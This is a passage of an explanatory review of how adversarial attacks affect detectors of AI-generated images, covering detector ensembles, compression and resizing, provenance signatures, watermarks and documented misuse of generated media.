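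Combining different kinds of evidence might work better. In RDD, one score measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs a picture, and an optional second score measures how well the diffusion network denoises the picture's latent. On 100 Midjourney pictures, the second score became more useful as the attacks grew stronger, because they moved the pictures away from what the network had learned. Adding this score reduced the effect of both attacks, though one much less than the other.

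Diao and colleagues report that two earlier methods that attack several detectors at once fooled other detectors 46% and 56% of the time when the attacked set contained convolutional and transformer models. When a frequency-based detector replaced one of the convolutional models, the rates fell to 13% and 15%. Fooling detectors that use different cues seems harder than fooling several similar ones. But a platform that flagged a picture whenever any of its detectors did would also get every detector's false alarms.

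### Compression and resizing

Social media platforms shrink and compress pictures, which can damage both the traces a generator leaves and the changes an attacker makes. Careful training can preserve much of a detector's accuracy on pictures that haven't been attacked. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on photographs and on generated pictures) above 80% under JPEG compression, resizing and blurring, in tests on nine generators. These tests don't show how the detector would respond to an adversarial picture.

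Mavali and colleagues tested attacks and image degradation together. Heavy degradation, a mixture of blur, shrinking, strong compression and noise, lowered the detectors' average AUROC on unattacked pictures from 87.5% to 66.6%. On pictures from the strongest attack, it raised AUROC from about zero to 28.2%. Degradation therefore weakened the attack but also made the detectors less accurate on unattacked pictures. Even after degradation, the detectors usually rated pictures from the strongest attack as less likely to be AI-generated than real ones.

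The other studies found something similar. Demchenko and colleagues report that slight compression improved detection of attacked pictures a little, but stronger compression cancelled the benefit. Diao and colleagues found that compression made transfer attacks less successful but hardly affected white-box ones. All of these results come from simulated handling rather than uploads to live platforms. Mavali and colleagues avoided live platforms because uploading the pictures could have broken the terms of service, and because platforms can change their compression without notice, which makes a test hard to repeat.

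### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record can document a picture's history directly, whereas a detector has to infer it from the pixels. A camera or editing program attaches information about how it made the file and adds a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that the signed content hasn't changed. Altering a few pixels to mislead a neural network doesn't help an attacker forge the signature, because forging it requires the signing key.

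A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator builds into the picture. It can remain when a website strips the file's metadata, but finding it still requires a program. A watermark is less independent of classifiers than a signature is, because that program may be a neural network, which could have some of the same weaknesses as a detector.

Mavali and colleagues describe the main limits of watermarks and metadata. Both require companies and platforms to agree on a standard and cooperate. People who want to deceive can use a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the watermark or metadata before sharing the picture. A missing record is weak evidence of deception, since most honest pictures may lack one too. The researchers' experiments cover only detectors, so they don't show how often either method would fail in practice.

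A valid record is more informative than a missing one. If a photographer keeps the signed original, an editor can compare it with a disputed copy. Redrawing the photograph with a diffusion model would change its pixels, so the original signature would no longer match. The mismatch would show that the copy had changed, but not that a generator was responsible. Even a valid signature authenticates only the file, not the scene, because a camera can sign a photograph of a generated picture on a screen.

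### Laboratory attacks and documented misuse

The attacks on detectors described here come from research and a contest. The test on HIVE is the closest to real use because it targeted a commercial product whose internal workings the attackers couldn't see. It was still a controlled experiment, and the researchers told the company about the weakness.

People do misuse generated media. Mavali and colleagues cite an FBI figure of nearly $893 million in losses reported in AI-related complaints in 2025. The cases involve fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and realistic videos. The total does not measure harm from still pictures or how often criminals altered a picture to evade a detector. Demchenko and colleagues also mention fake profiles, fraud and false news, again without describing an adversarial attack.

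*RAID* describes a generated picture that spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market, even though people quickly exposed it as fake. An ordinary detector can recognise it. *RAID* adds adversarial changes that let the picture evade that detector and others, but the original caused its damage without them.

Evading a detector may often take no special effort, since many detectors miss pictures from generators that weren't in their training data. People who want to deceive therefore have little reason to run a computationally heavy search. The latent attack by Zhou and colleagues needed about 79 GB of graphics memory and full access to the detector. The pixel attacks need far less memory, and several transfer to other detectors, so computing requirements alone don't rule out their use. Known cases would be a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because a picture that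 fools both the detector and its viewers may never be investigated.
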